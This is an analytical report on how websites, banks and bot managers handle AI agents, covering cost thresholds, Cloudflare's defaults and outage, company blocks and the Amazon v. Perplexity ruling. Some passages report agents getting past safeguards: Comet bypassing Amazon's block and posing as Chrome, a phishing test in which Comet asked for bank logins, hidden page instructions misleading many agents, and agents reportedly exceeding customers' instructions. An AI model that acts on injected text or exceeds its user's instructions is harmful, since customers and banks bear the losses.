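| 1 | $20.49 | none |

At q = 1 the challenge is worse than admitting everyone, because it stops no attackers and still wastes customers' time.

The range in the last column disappears at q = 0.9 because its two limits meet there. A challenge beats admitting when p is above k/(k + (1 − q)A), and it beats refusing when p is below (R − k)/(R − k + qA). These limits are equal when q = 1 − k/R, which is 0.9 here because a challenge costs a customer a tenth as much as a refusal. A challenge must therefore stop more than a tenth of unauthorised requests to be worth using at any p. This condition doesn't depend on A, so a weak challenge doesn't become worthwhile when more money is at stake.

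The formula assumes that every legitimate user passes the challenge. If a fifth of legitimate requests came from customers' agents that couldn't pass, each of those requests would cost $5 instead of $0.50, and the challenge would cost $3.37 at q = 0.1. That is still cheaper than refusing everybody, but all the extra cost would fall on people who use agents.

The value of q depends on the challenge and the attacker. Leading AI models now solve many common CAPTCHA puzzles, so q may be high for a puzzle if the attacker uses such a model. A code sent to a registered phone should stop most attackers who have only stolen a session, but it won't stop one who persuades the customer to approve the change.

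European payment data show both effects. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. This difference doesn't measure q directly, since payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons. The EBA also warns that fraudsters increasingly manipulate customers into authenticating fraudulent payments themselves. As attackers learn, q can therefore rise for the same check.

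Waiting is another way to put off the decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. The bank could hold a payee change for a day and notify the customer, who can cancel it. If nine in ten customers would catch a false change, and the delay costs legitimate users $0.50 each, the average cost is $2.49, the same as for a challenge with q = 0.1.

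The delay and the challenge have opposite defaults. If the customer doesn't respond, the challenge leaves the old account number in place, whereas the delay lets the new one take effect. The delay is better for a customer whose agent can't pass a challenge, but riskier for one who is on holiday and not reading messages.

### Attackers respond to the default

Attackers can change what their requests look like once they know which ones the bank admits. The threshold rule doesn't account for this because it treats p as fixed.

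Suppose that 90,000 of the bank's 100,000 payee changes look human, and 90 of those (0.1%) are unauthorised. The other 10,000 look automated, and 410 of those (4.1%) are unauthorised. The bank refuses any group in which more than 0.5% of requests are unauthorised, so it admits the requests that look human and refuses the rest. The attackers then make their software look human. Now 500 of the 90,410 human-looking requests are unauthorised, or about 0.55%, so under the same rule the bank refuses them all. The 9,590 requests that still look automated are all legitimate, but if the bank starts admitting those instead, the attackers can make their software look automated again.

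*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a contest between an attacker, who weighs the gain from an attack against the penalty for getting caught, and a defender, who weighs catching attackers against raising false alarms. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only in the most rewarding forms. The defender has to choose at random among several thresholds, each based on how much the attacker stands to gain, because the attacker can learn to stay just below a fixed one.

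For the bank, this suggests sending some challenges at random, even to customers who look normal, and more challenges for actions worth more to a thief. The model fits the bank imperfectly because it assumes that attackers keep their gains even when the defender detects them. That assumption fits a scraper that has already copied a page better than a thief whose payee change the bank has blocked.

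The EBA found that new types of fraud often target payments that are exempt from the authentication check. Terrorists may exploit airport security in a similar way, since some passengers are searched more thoroughly than others and terrorists can make trial trips to find out which ones. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, concluded that improving the basic check for everyone might reduce attacks more than getting better at picking out suspicious passengers.

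Honest operators face the same incentive to look human. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found that about one in five popular sites refused a visitor that named itself as an AI agent but served it the same page when it gave a browser's name. Some AI products already use browser names, whatever their reason. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced page requests from the chatbot Solar that used the names of Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. If honest agents stop naming themselves, the visitors that still do will no longer be typical of agents, and the bank will have less information for estimating p.

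### Losses that come all at once

Two risks can have the same expected loss but very different worst outcomes. If 10,000 customers have agents that each have a 0.1% chance of making an unauthorised payee change that costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10,000. If the failures are independent, the bank will usually see about 4 to 16 of them, which it can budget for. But if all the agents use the same model and read the same web page, one hidden instruction might mislead them all. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected loss is still $10,000, but the actual loss would be either nothing or $10 million.

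The threshold rule can't distinguish between these cases, because the bank applies it to each request separately. The bank could use a higher A when many similar requests arrive together, or cap the number of payee changes it accepts in an hour until someone has looked at them. It should also use a higher A for actions it can't undo. It can restore an old account number before the rent goes out, but once the rent has gone out, it may never recover the money.

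False refusals can also come in large groups. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediary companies were responsible for the refusals they measured. A $5 estimate for R assumes that the customer can phone the bank or go elsewhere. If many banks bought the same detection service, a customer it misjudged might have no alternative, and the true R would be much higher.

### Who pays for the mistakes

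So far, A and R have included everybody's losses. A bank that considers only its own losses will choose a different threshold. The EBA reports that customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying. If the bank bore only 15% of the $1,000 loss in the payee example, its own A would be $150, and its threshold would rise from 0.5% to 3.2%. At p = 2%, the bank would admit the request, because admitting would cost it $3 on average and refusing would cost $4.90. The full cost of admitting would still average $20, and the customer would bear most of it.

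The bank can also refuse requests it should admit. Suppose it pays for all the fraud but loses only $0.50 when it refuses a legitimate customer, who bears the other $4.50 in wasted time and late fees. The bank's threshold would then be 0.05%. At p = 0.2%, it would refuse the request to save itself $1.50 on average, even though admitting it would lower the combined expected loss to the bank and customer by about $3.

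In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved a related result about institutions that raise their standards because people game them. In their model, people can improve how they look to a classifier at some cost, as some borrowers open extra credit lines to raise their credit scores. The "social burden" is the average cost to a deserving person of being accepted. Whenever an institution becomes more accurate by raising its threshold above the level it would choose if nobody gamed the system, the social burden rises too. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and a stricter threshold then widens the gap.

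Their proof assumes that people who are more likely to deserve acceptance find it easier to reach the required standard. That seems reasonable for loans, but a test of mouse movements could reverse it. An attacker can write software that moves a pointer, while a blind customer who navigates by keyboard may have no practical way to pass. A stricter test would then be harder for the honest customer than for the thief, so the bank could judge users less accurately and also lose customers.

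## What do websites do by default with traffic they cannot classify?

Most websites admit a visitor that looks like an ordinary browser, even if it could be an agent. HasData, which sells web-scraping tools, tested publishers' sites in 2026 by requesting pages from the same data-centre address under different names. The sites served the page 83.8% of the time when the request carried a browser's name, and 54.2% of the time when it carried the name GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. Some sites may have refused "GPTBot" because the address wasn't OpenAI's. But few people browse from a data centre, and most publishers still let the supposed browser in.

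Banks and shops have more to lose than publishers, and several confirmed in autumn 2026 that they were blocking agents. However, they still let in agents they don't recognise, treating them as customers.

### From score to decision

Many large sites use a bot manager, a service that sits between visitors and the site's own server. When a visitor to a bank's site asks to change a payee, the bot manager collects signals such as the network address, the browser's name and fingerprint, and perhaps mouse movements, and a model turns them into a bot score. The bank's rules combine the score with other facts, such as which page the visitor requested, to determine whether the bot manager allows the request, challenges the visitor, slows the visitor down or blocks the request.

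Cloudflare, one of the largest providers, works this way. According to Cloudflare (2025), its model scores every request that crosses its network, using about 60 features of the request. The company updates the file that lists these features every few minutes to keep up with new bots. Customers decide what to do with the score.

On the 0 to 100 scale used earlier for the bank, where a high score means software is likely, the bank's rules might look like this:

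| Bot score | Reading the branch opening hours | Changing a payee |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Allow | Allow |
| 20 to 80 | Allow | Challenge |
| Over 80 | Slow down | Block |

The middle row is the bank's default for traffic it can't classify. Only the bank can set this default, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Here the bank fails open for requests to see its opening hours, but asks for more proof before it changes a payee.

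A bot manager of this kind lets through any request that matches no rule. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, it is a list of who must stay out, so a gap in it can go unnoticed. For example, a bank could pay for scores that estimate whether each visitor is software but never write a rule for the payee page. Requests to that page would then be scored and let through whatever the score.

Well-known bots are an exception, because the provider can look them up in a directory. Cloudflare calls a bot "Verified" if its operator identifies it honestly and doesn't abuse the access. Until July 2026 it allowed Verified bots by default. Under the new settings, which Lee and Becker announced in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*, a Verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category. Cloudflare still blocks bots that it recognises as bots but hasn't verified.

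Sites can't refuse all automated traffic because there is so much of it. The security company Imperva classed 51% of web traffic in 2024 as automated, while its competitor Akamai has published a figure of about 42%. Both companies sell protection against bots, and both count an agent that passes for a person as human. Their figures also cover all automated software, including search crawlers, and predate the personal agents that companies launched in autumn 2026. They are therefore a poor guide to how many of a bank's visitors are AI agents.

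### Cloudflare's defaults of September 2026

If a site owner never chooses a setting, the provider's default applies. Cloudflare's defaults affect many sites because more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network, according to Lee and Becker.

In July 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced separate settings for three kinds of bot. Search bots index pages so that a service can answer questions about them later, and Training bots collect text for building AI models. Agent bots act for a person, usually in real time, and range from programs that fetch a page for a chatbot to AI models that operate a browser. For each kind, a site's owner can block the bots everywhere, block them only on pages with advertisements, or allow them. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default allowed Search bots everywhere on new domains and blocked Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements.

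Cloudflare's announcement mentions only new domains, but eWeek's *Deadline Set* and Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported that existing customers on the free plan would switch too, unless they had changed their settings or opted out. TinyFish, which sells AI agents and so has an interest in open access, argues that most people never change defaults, so Cloudflare's choice becomes the policy of much of the web.

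Lee and Becker justify the rule by treating an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. An agent that reads a recipe and reports the ingredients brings the site no advertising income. But blocking the agent helps the site only if the user then visits in person. If the agent gets the recipe from another site, the owner loses a reader and saves only a little computing.

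The default also has little to do with how much harm an agent could cause. It does not block agents from a bank's payee page, which carries no advertisements, but it blocks them from reading an article that does. The comparison in the last section supported the opposite, failing open for reading and closed for payees. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) attributes the blocking of shopping agents to Amazon and the new Cloudflare defaults, and advises charities to check their donation and checkout pages. Those pages rarely carry advertisements either, so the default is more likely to stop an agent on the article that links to the donation page.

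For the rule to work, Cloudflare has to detect whether a page displays advertisements, which it does automatically, and recognise the visitor as an agent. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, each setting blocks the Verified bots in a category, plus unverified bots that Cloudflare assigns to it. An agent that Cloudflare mistakes for a person belongs to no category, so the site treats it like a human visitor. This may be what usually happens with agents in browsers, since Cloudflare's free tools stopped few of them in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

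Cloudflare is stricter with a known bot that has several purposes. It applies the most restrictive rule that matches any of them, so a customer who blocks Training also blocks Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, which Cloudflare classes as crawling for both search and training. Cloudflare wants their operators to run a separate crawler for each purpose. Until they do, a site owner who only meant to keep pages out of training data could also remove them from search results.

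### Which companies block, admit or charge agents

Amazon's decision to block Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, drew the most attention. Amazon first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site. Meta declined, and by 21 September Amazon had blocked the agent, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Muse users now see a message in which Amazon objects to "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" and notes that customers have agreed to its terms, according to Kitson's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (2026).

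Fielding (2026) reports in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* that Amazon called Muse a safety risk. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained more specifically that Muse captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta had said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage that the AI model cannot read. Both accounts can be true, because Meta still holds the passwords even if the model can't read them.

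Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud, so Amazon could probably recognise it by its network addresses even though it didn't identify itself.

Amazon also has money at stake. TechSpot notes that Amazon's advertising business took in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of the company's revenue, and an agent has no reason to look at sponsored listings. Amazon offers its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites.

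US banks gave security as their reason. In October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a narrower statement from a spokesperson, who said that JPMorgan refuses agents that try to get into an account with a customer's banking credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers, which pass account data to other companies. The refusal applies only "when we detect" an agent, so an agent that JPMorgan misses has whatever access the customer has.

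Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi as also restricting outside agents. The evidence of harm is weaker than the number of bans might suggest. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

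Banks may also have a commercial motive. Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move that money to wherever it earns the most. Paying 1.5% interest on all of it would cost the banks about $24 billion a year, which is an upper limit because many customers would never move their money. JPMorgan's support for data sharing doesn't show which motive matters more, because permission to read a balance doesn't let an agent move the money.

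In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but users have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. The bank built this connection for software, so it doesn't need to guess whether requests made through it come from software.

Other companies have set terms for agents or picked partners. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report from The Verge at length. According to that report, Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, the broker Charles Schwab confirmed that it blocks agents from accounts, and Meta has made deals that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. Huxiu reports that, among travel sites, Booking refuses agents while Expedia works with them.

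Websites may block some agents by accident. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but The Verge doesn't report that either company announced a ban. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three explanations for a blocked agent: a security policy, a filter that mistakes it for a scraper, or a deliberate decision by the company. The user usually can't tell which one applies.

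Walmart's bot filter flagged an AI agent as suspicious even though management had decided to admit it. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article, reports that the agent, Muse, ran into Walmart's checks for human visitors although Walmart is one of Meta's partners. Walmart said it had not designed the checks to block Muse.

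Reports about Delta Air Lines also conflict. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA's summary, Delta said it has no integration for outside agents to book through, but did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any of them.

Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises Meta's reply to the blocks as saying that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. This fairly describes a false refusal, although Meta would benefit if shops accepted the argument. It is less persuasive for a bank, where the customer may also lose money if the agent makes a mistake.

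### Why robots.txt cannot settle the matter

For decades, websites have been able to give bots instructions in a file called robots.txt, which names a bot and lists the parts of the site it should stay out of. The lines `User-agent: ChatGPT-User` and `Disallow: /` ask the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT to stay out of the whole site. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported that Amazon had added a rule against that program.

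The file can't block bots. It works only if a bot downloads it, finds the lines that apply and follows them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ignoring it isn't illegal but is generally considered bad etiquette. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* likewise says that the bots named in Amazon's rule could ignore it.

Sites do not always enforce their own robots.txt files. HasData found that 39.5% of bans on GPTBot had no effect because the sites served the page anyway. Some owners may only want to state a preference, but others may believe the file blocks bots.

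Robots.txt has a more basic problem with agents that look like browsers, because a rule must name the agent it applies to. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Muse had no name of its own for Amazon to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use. Listing Chrome instead would have had no effect, since browsers don't check robots.txt before they open a page.

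A site can use an asterisk in robots.txt to address every bot. But the operator of an agent in the customer's own browser can argue that the file is for crawlers, which move through a site on their own, and that the agent is only opening pages its user asked for. The site also can't use the file to separate agents that have a customer's permission from those that don't, which is the distinction that matters most to the bank. A single rule rarely suits even the bots that give their names. Manic (2026), in *The AI User-Agent Landscape in 2026*, counts at least five kinds of AI visitor, with different access rules and ways of identifying themselves.

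Robots.txt fails open, because a bot may enter a site if the file has no rule that applies to it. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 landing pages and found that 34.1% of sites had a robots.txt file with no position on AI, and another 24.2% had no file. Another 27.2% barred all bots, which includes AI crawlers. Only 12.7% banned AI crawlers by name, and 1.8% explicitly allowed them. Zyte sells scraping services, but anyone can download these files and check.

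Some companies are adding more detail to the instructions. Cloudflare is testing a line that tells bots whether they may store a page, quote it with a link, or reproduce it in full. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this line also only expresses a preference and does not block bots. Cloudflare's bot manager can remove a bot's Verified status for ignoring the line, but this penalty only affects bots that have identified themselves and have that status.

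### When Cloudflare's classifier broke

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's bot classifier failed for about three hours and took a large part of the web offline. The company's post-mortem describes what happens to a site's traffic when the classifier cannot score it.

The trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A routine query built the bot model's feature list from that database. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second part. The software that reads the list had a fixed limit of 200 features, well above the usual 60 or so, and the new list exceeded it. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, saw sites begin to return server errors at about 11:30. The errors it saw occurred when Cloudflare's bot manager tried to evaluate requests.

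Cloudflare was then moving customers from an old proxy, the software that relays their traffic, to a new one, and the two failed in different ways. On the new proxy, FL2, an unhandled error crashed the program. Visitors, human or automated, got an error page if their request depended on the bot module. In effect, FL2 failed closed, although the post-mortem describes a programming error and mentions no decision to refuse traffic.

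The old proxy, FL, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means the visitor is probably software. Sites with rules to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while sites that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

Cloudflare's scores normally run from 1 to 99, so a zero meant that the system had no answer. A rule such as "block anything under 30" treats a zero as a bot and blocks the request. If low scores had stood for people instead, the same zero would have let every bot through. Whether customers' rules blocked or admitted unscored traffic during the outage therefore depended on the direction of the scale, which had nothing to do with outages.

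Cloudflare's Turnstile, which some sites relied on as a backup check for doubtful visitors, also failed to load. Turnstile was on the login page of Cloudflare's own control panel too, so most customers couldn't log in. A shop that wanted to switch off its blocking rule couldn't have done so unless somebody there was already logged in.

Cloudflare's other products failed in different ways. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed. People who tried to log in got an error page instead of the application, though those with existing sessions kept working. The email security service came closer to failing open. It lost one of its sources on the reputation of network addresses but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection.

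Cloudflare's engineers also took a long time to find the cause. The system rebuilt the feature list every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers produced the bad version, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected a large attack, and engineers who suspect an attack have good reason not to fail open by manually switching off the bot filter. At 13:05 the team moved Access and a storage service to the old proxy, which reduced the damage. At 14:30 it restored an earlier version of the feature list, and most traffic recovered. The remaining services were back by 17:06.

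Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. In its post-mortem, the company promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the whole network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors, but it did not commit to failing open.

Cloudflare made that commitment after a second outage on 5 December, which ThousandEyes also recorded. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare said it was replacing hard failures in its critical systems with fail-open error handling. If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software should log the error and either return to a known working version or pass traffic on without a score. Cloudflare also said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

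Letting through traffic that had no bot score would have kept most sites online in November, but a bank that relied only on the score would have had no bot protection for three hours. Such a bank would need a separate rule for requests with no score. The rule could let visitors read the opening hours but still require confirmation on a registered phone before anyone changes a payee.

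## May a website turn away an agent that its user has authorised?

In the United States, a website can usually turn away an agent even if a customer sent it. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in the leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, that Amazon probably could not use anti-hacking law against Perplexity for helping customers shop with its AI browser, Comet. But the court did not order Amazon to let Comet in.

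### How the dispute began

Suppose a customer asks Comet's assistant to buy printer paper from Amazon. The browser loads an Amazon page, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which link to click. The assistant clicks the link in the customer's browser, the browser requests the next page from Amazon, and the process repeats. According to EFF, the browser never sends the customer's Amazon password to Perplexity's servers.

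The companies first disagreed over an earlier product. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make it hard for customers to return goods. By the lawyer's account, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms.

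Comet used customers' own accounts instead. Amazon noticed this in August 2025 and complained that Comet was posing as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on someone's behalf. Perplexity called Amazon's threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

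### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and so obtained information from a protected computer. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

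Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts into one place. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to get promotional messages sent. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked it, but Power Ventures got around the block. The court held that users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. The bank can turn that person away even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

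On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco reached a similar conclusion about Comet. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, because Amazon had probably not authorised the access, even if its customers had. She saw "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, but WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she also considered it a close question.

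The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Perplexity had asked Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. The judge refused because there was too little information to estimate those losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

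The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the judge delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which put it on hold for the whole appeal.

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers?

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously threw out the injunction. Their decision depended on the word "accesses". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself was accessing its servers.

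The judges first found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, because all the traffic to Amazon came from the customer's browser. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The judges then asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers by using the assistant as its tool. Amazon argued that it had, because Perplexity's servers told the assistant where to go. The judges answered that the customer, not Perplexity, was using the tool. They added that the assistant itself couldn't be the party that accessed Amazon, because "whoever" in the statute means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory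 purposes".

*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the court in that case concentrated on authorisation and assumed without much analysis that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges in the Comet case thought Comet was closer to the software in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet also clicks and types, but the developer's servers did not communicate with the website in either case.

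The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that under Amazon's reading, customers could face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

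Finally, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to Cooley, they thought the claim that Comet might miss the best price or product was abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them.

### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Comet had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to companies whose own systems enter a website after its operator has told them to stop.

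An agent that runs in the operator's cloud might fall into that group. If a customer sends such an agent to buy printer paper, the operator's computer requests the pages from Amazon. This looks much more like what Power Ventures did. The judges said that more direct contact with a website, or more control by the developer, could lead to a different result. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites.

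This distinction makes sense as a reading of the word "access", but it is a poor guide to risk. The customer gives the same permission in both cases, and the operator's AI can choose the same clicks and make the same mistakes. The ruling also gives websites the least legal help against agents on the customer's own computer, which are the hardest for them to detect.

The decision may also expose customers to legal claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Comet's users, since they are the ones who access its site. An anti-hacking claim against a customer using their own account would probably be difficult to win. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access when they obtain information they are entitled to, even if their purpose is improper. A claim for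 breaking Amazon's terms of service could be stronger, and the judges in Amazon's case noted that their ruling did not stop the company from regulating access through those terms.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider in August. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

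The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns the route of Comet's traffic, because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

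### Why Amazon can still refuse Comet

The August ruling took away one way of suing Perplexity, but Amazon can still block a request without winning a lawsuit. It blocked Meta's agent, Muse, within seven weeks of the ruling. The ruling also doesn't require a bank to accept a payee change from Comet.

Websites can also sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not access "without authorization". The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Contract law may be harder to use against Comet, because the customer has agreed to Amazon's terms and Perplexity may argue that it hasn't. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use Comet, but it would lose their business.

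A website could also claim trespass to chattels, which covers interference with somebody's property, including computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a similar claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. A few purchases by Comet would probably not meet that standard.

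The ruling matters most to websites that let agents in because they can't recognise them. Before August, such a website could hope that a court would order an agent's operator to keep it out. In the western states, the website now has to detect the agent on its own or rely on its terms of use. Other federal appeals courts may still read the CFAA differently.

### The argument for a right to delegate

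In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that the law should protect people who use agents. Writing before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, they accept that existing law gives websites wide freedom to block agents, and they propose three principles for changing that law.

The first is delegation. A person who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, and websites should need a good reason to prevent this. The agent exercises the user's right rather than its own, just as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. The paper also compares an agent to a browser, which a website should not be able to choose for its visitors.

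Websites can stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, which is an argument for letting them turn away agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account gets something for free that they might otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. That is true of the software, but the company that runs it does benefit. Perplexity can attract users by offering to shop on Amazon, and it may learn what they buy. The paper partly deals with this by treating an agent that collects training data on the side as exceeding its user's permission.

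Under the second principle, transparency, websites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the person who authorised them. Where people may browse anonymously, an agent could prove that somebody has authorised it without naming that person.

Comet did not meet this standard. Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to give the assistant a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Pattison and colleagues say that websites cannot be expected to honour a delegation they cannot verify, so even under their proposal Amazon would have had grounds to refuse Comet as it was.

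But operators have little reason to identify their agents if doing so gets the agents blocked. The third principle, proportional restriction, is meant to solve this. A restriction would have to address a concrete risk and be the mildest measure that works, and its harms could not outweigh its benefits. Evidence of risk could come from real incidents or from tests showing how an agent could cause harm. Good reasons for a restriction would include fraud, server costs and other people's privacy, but not keeping customers locked in or protecting a company from competitors.

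Under this test, the bank could let an identified agent read a balance but require the customer to confirm a new payee on a registered phone. A site-wide ban on agents would be harder to defend.

None of this is law. The paper suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that secretly block agents while giving customers the impression of full access. It also suggests that new legislation is most likely to succeed on transparency.

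### The websites' case for refusing

Amazon demands that Perplexity's agents identify themselves and leave if Amazon refuses them access. Pattison and colleagues accept the first demand, so the disagreement is over whether a website needs a good reason for refusing.

Security is the best reason for a website to turn away an authorised agent. A customer can give an agent permission to shop without knowing how easily someone else could hijack it. Kaba's letter cited reports that attackers could make Comet leak data, and a test in which Comet followed a phishing email to a malicious site and asked its user for bank login details. A browser without an assistant wouldn't do this on its own, which weakens the comparison between agents and browsers. The website may also have to deal with the consequences, even though it didn't choose the agent.

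The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by Amazon's security evidence, but it was deciding whether to keep an injunction, not whether Comet was safe. The tests cited in the letter would be evidence of a concrete risk under the paper's third principle. They would justify extra checks on purchases more easily than a ban on viewing products, which anyone can do on Amazon without logging in.

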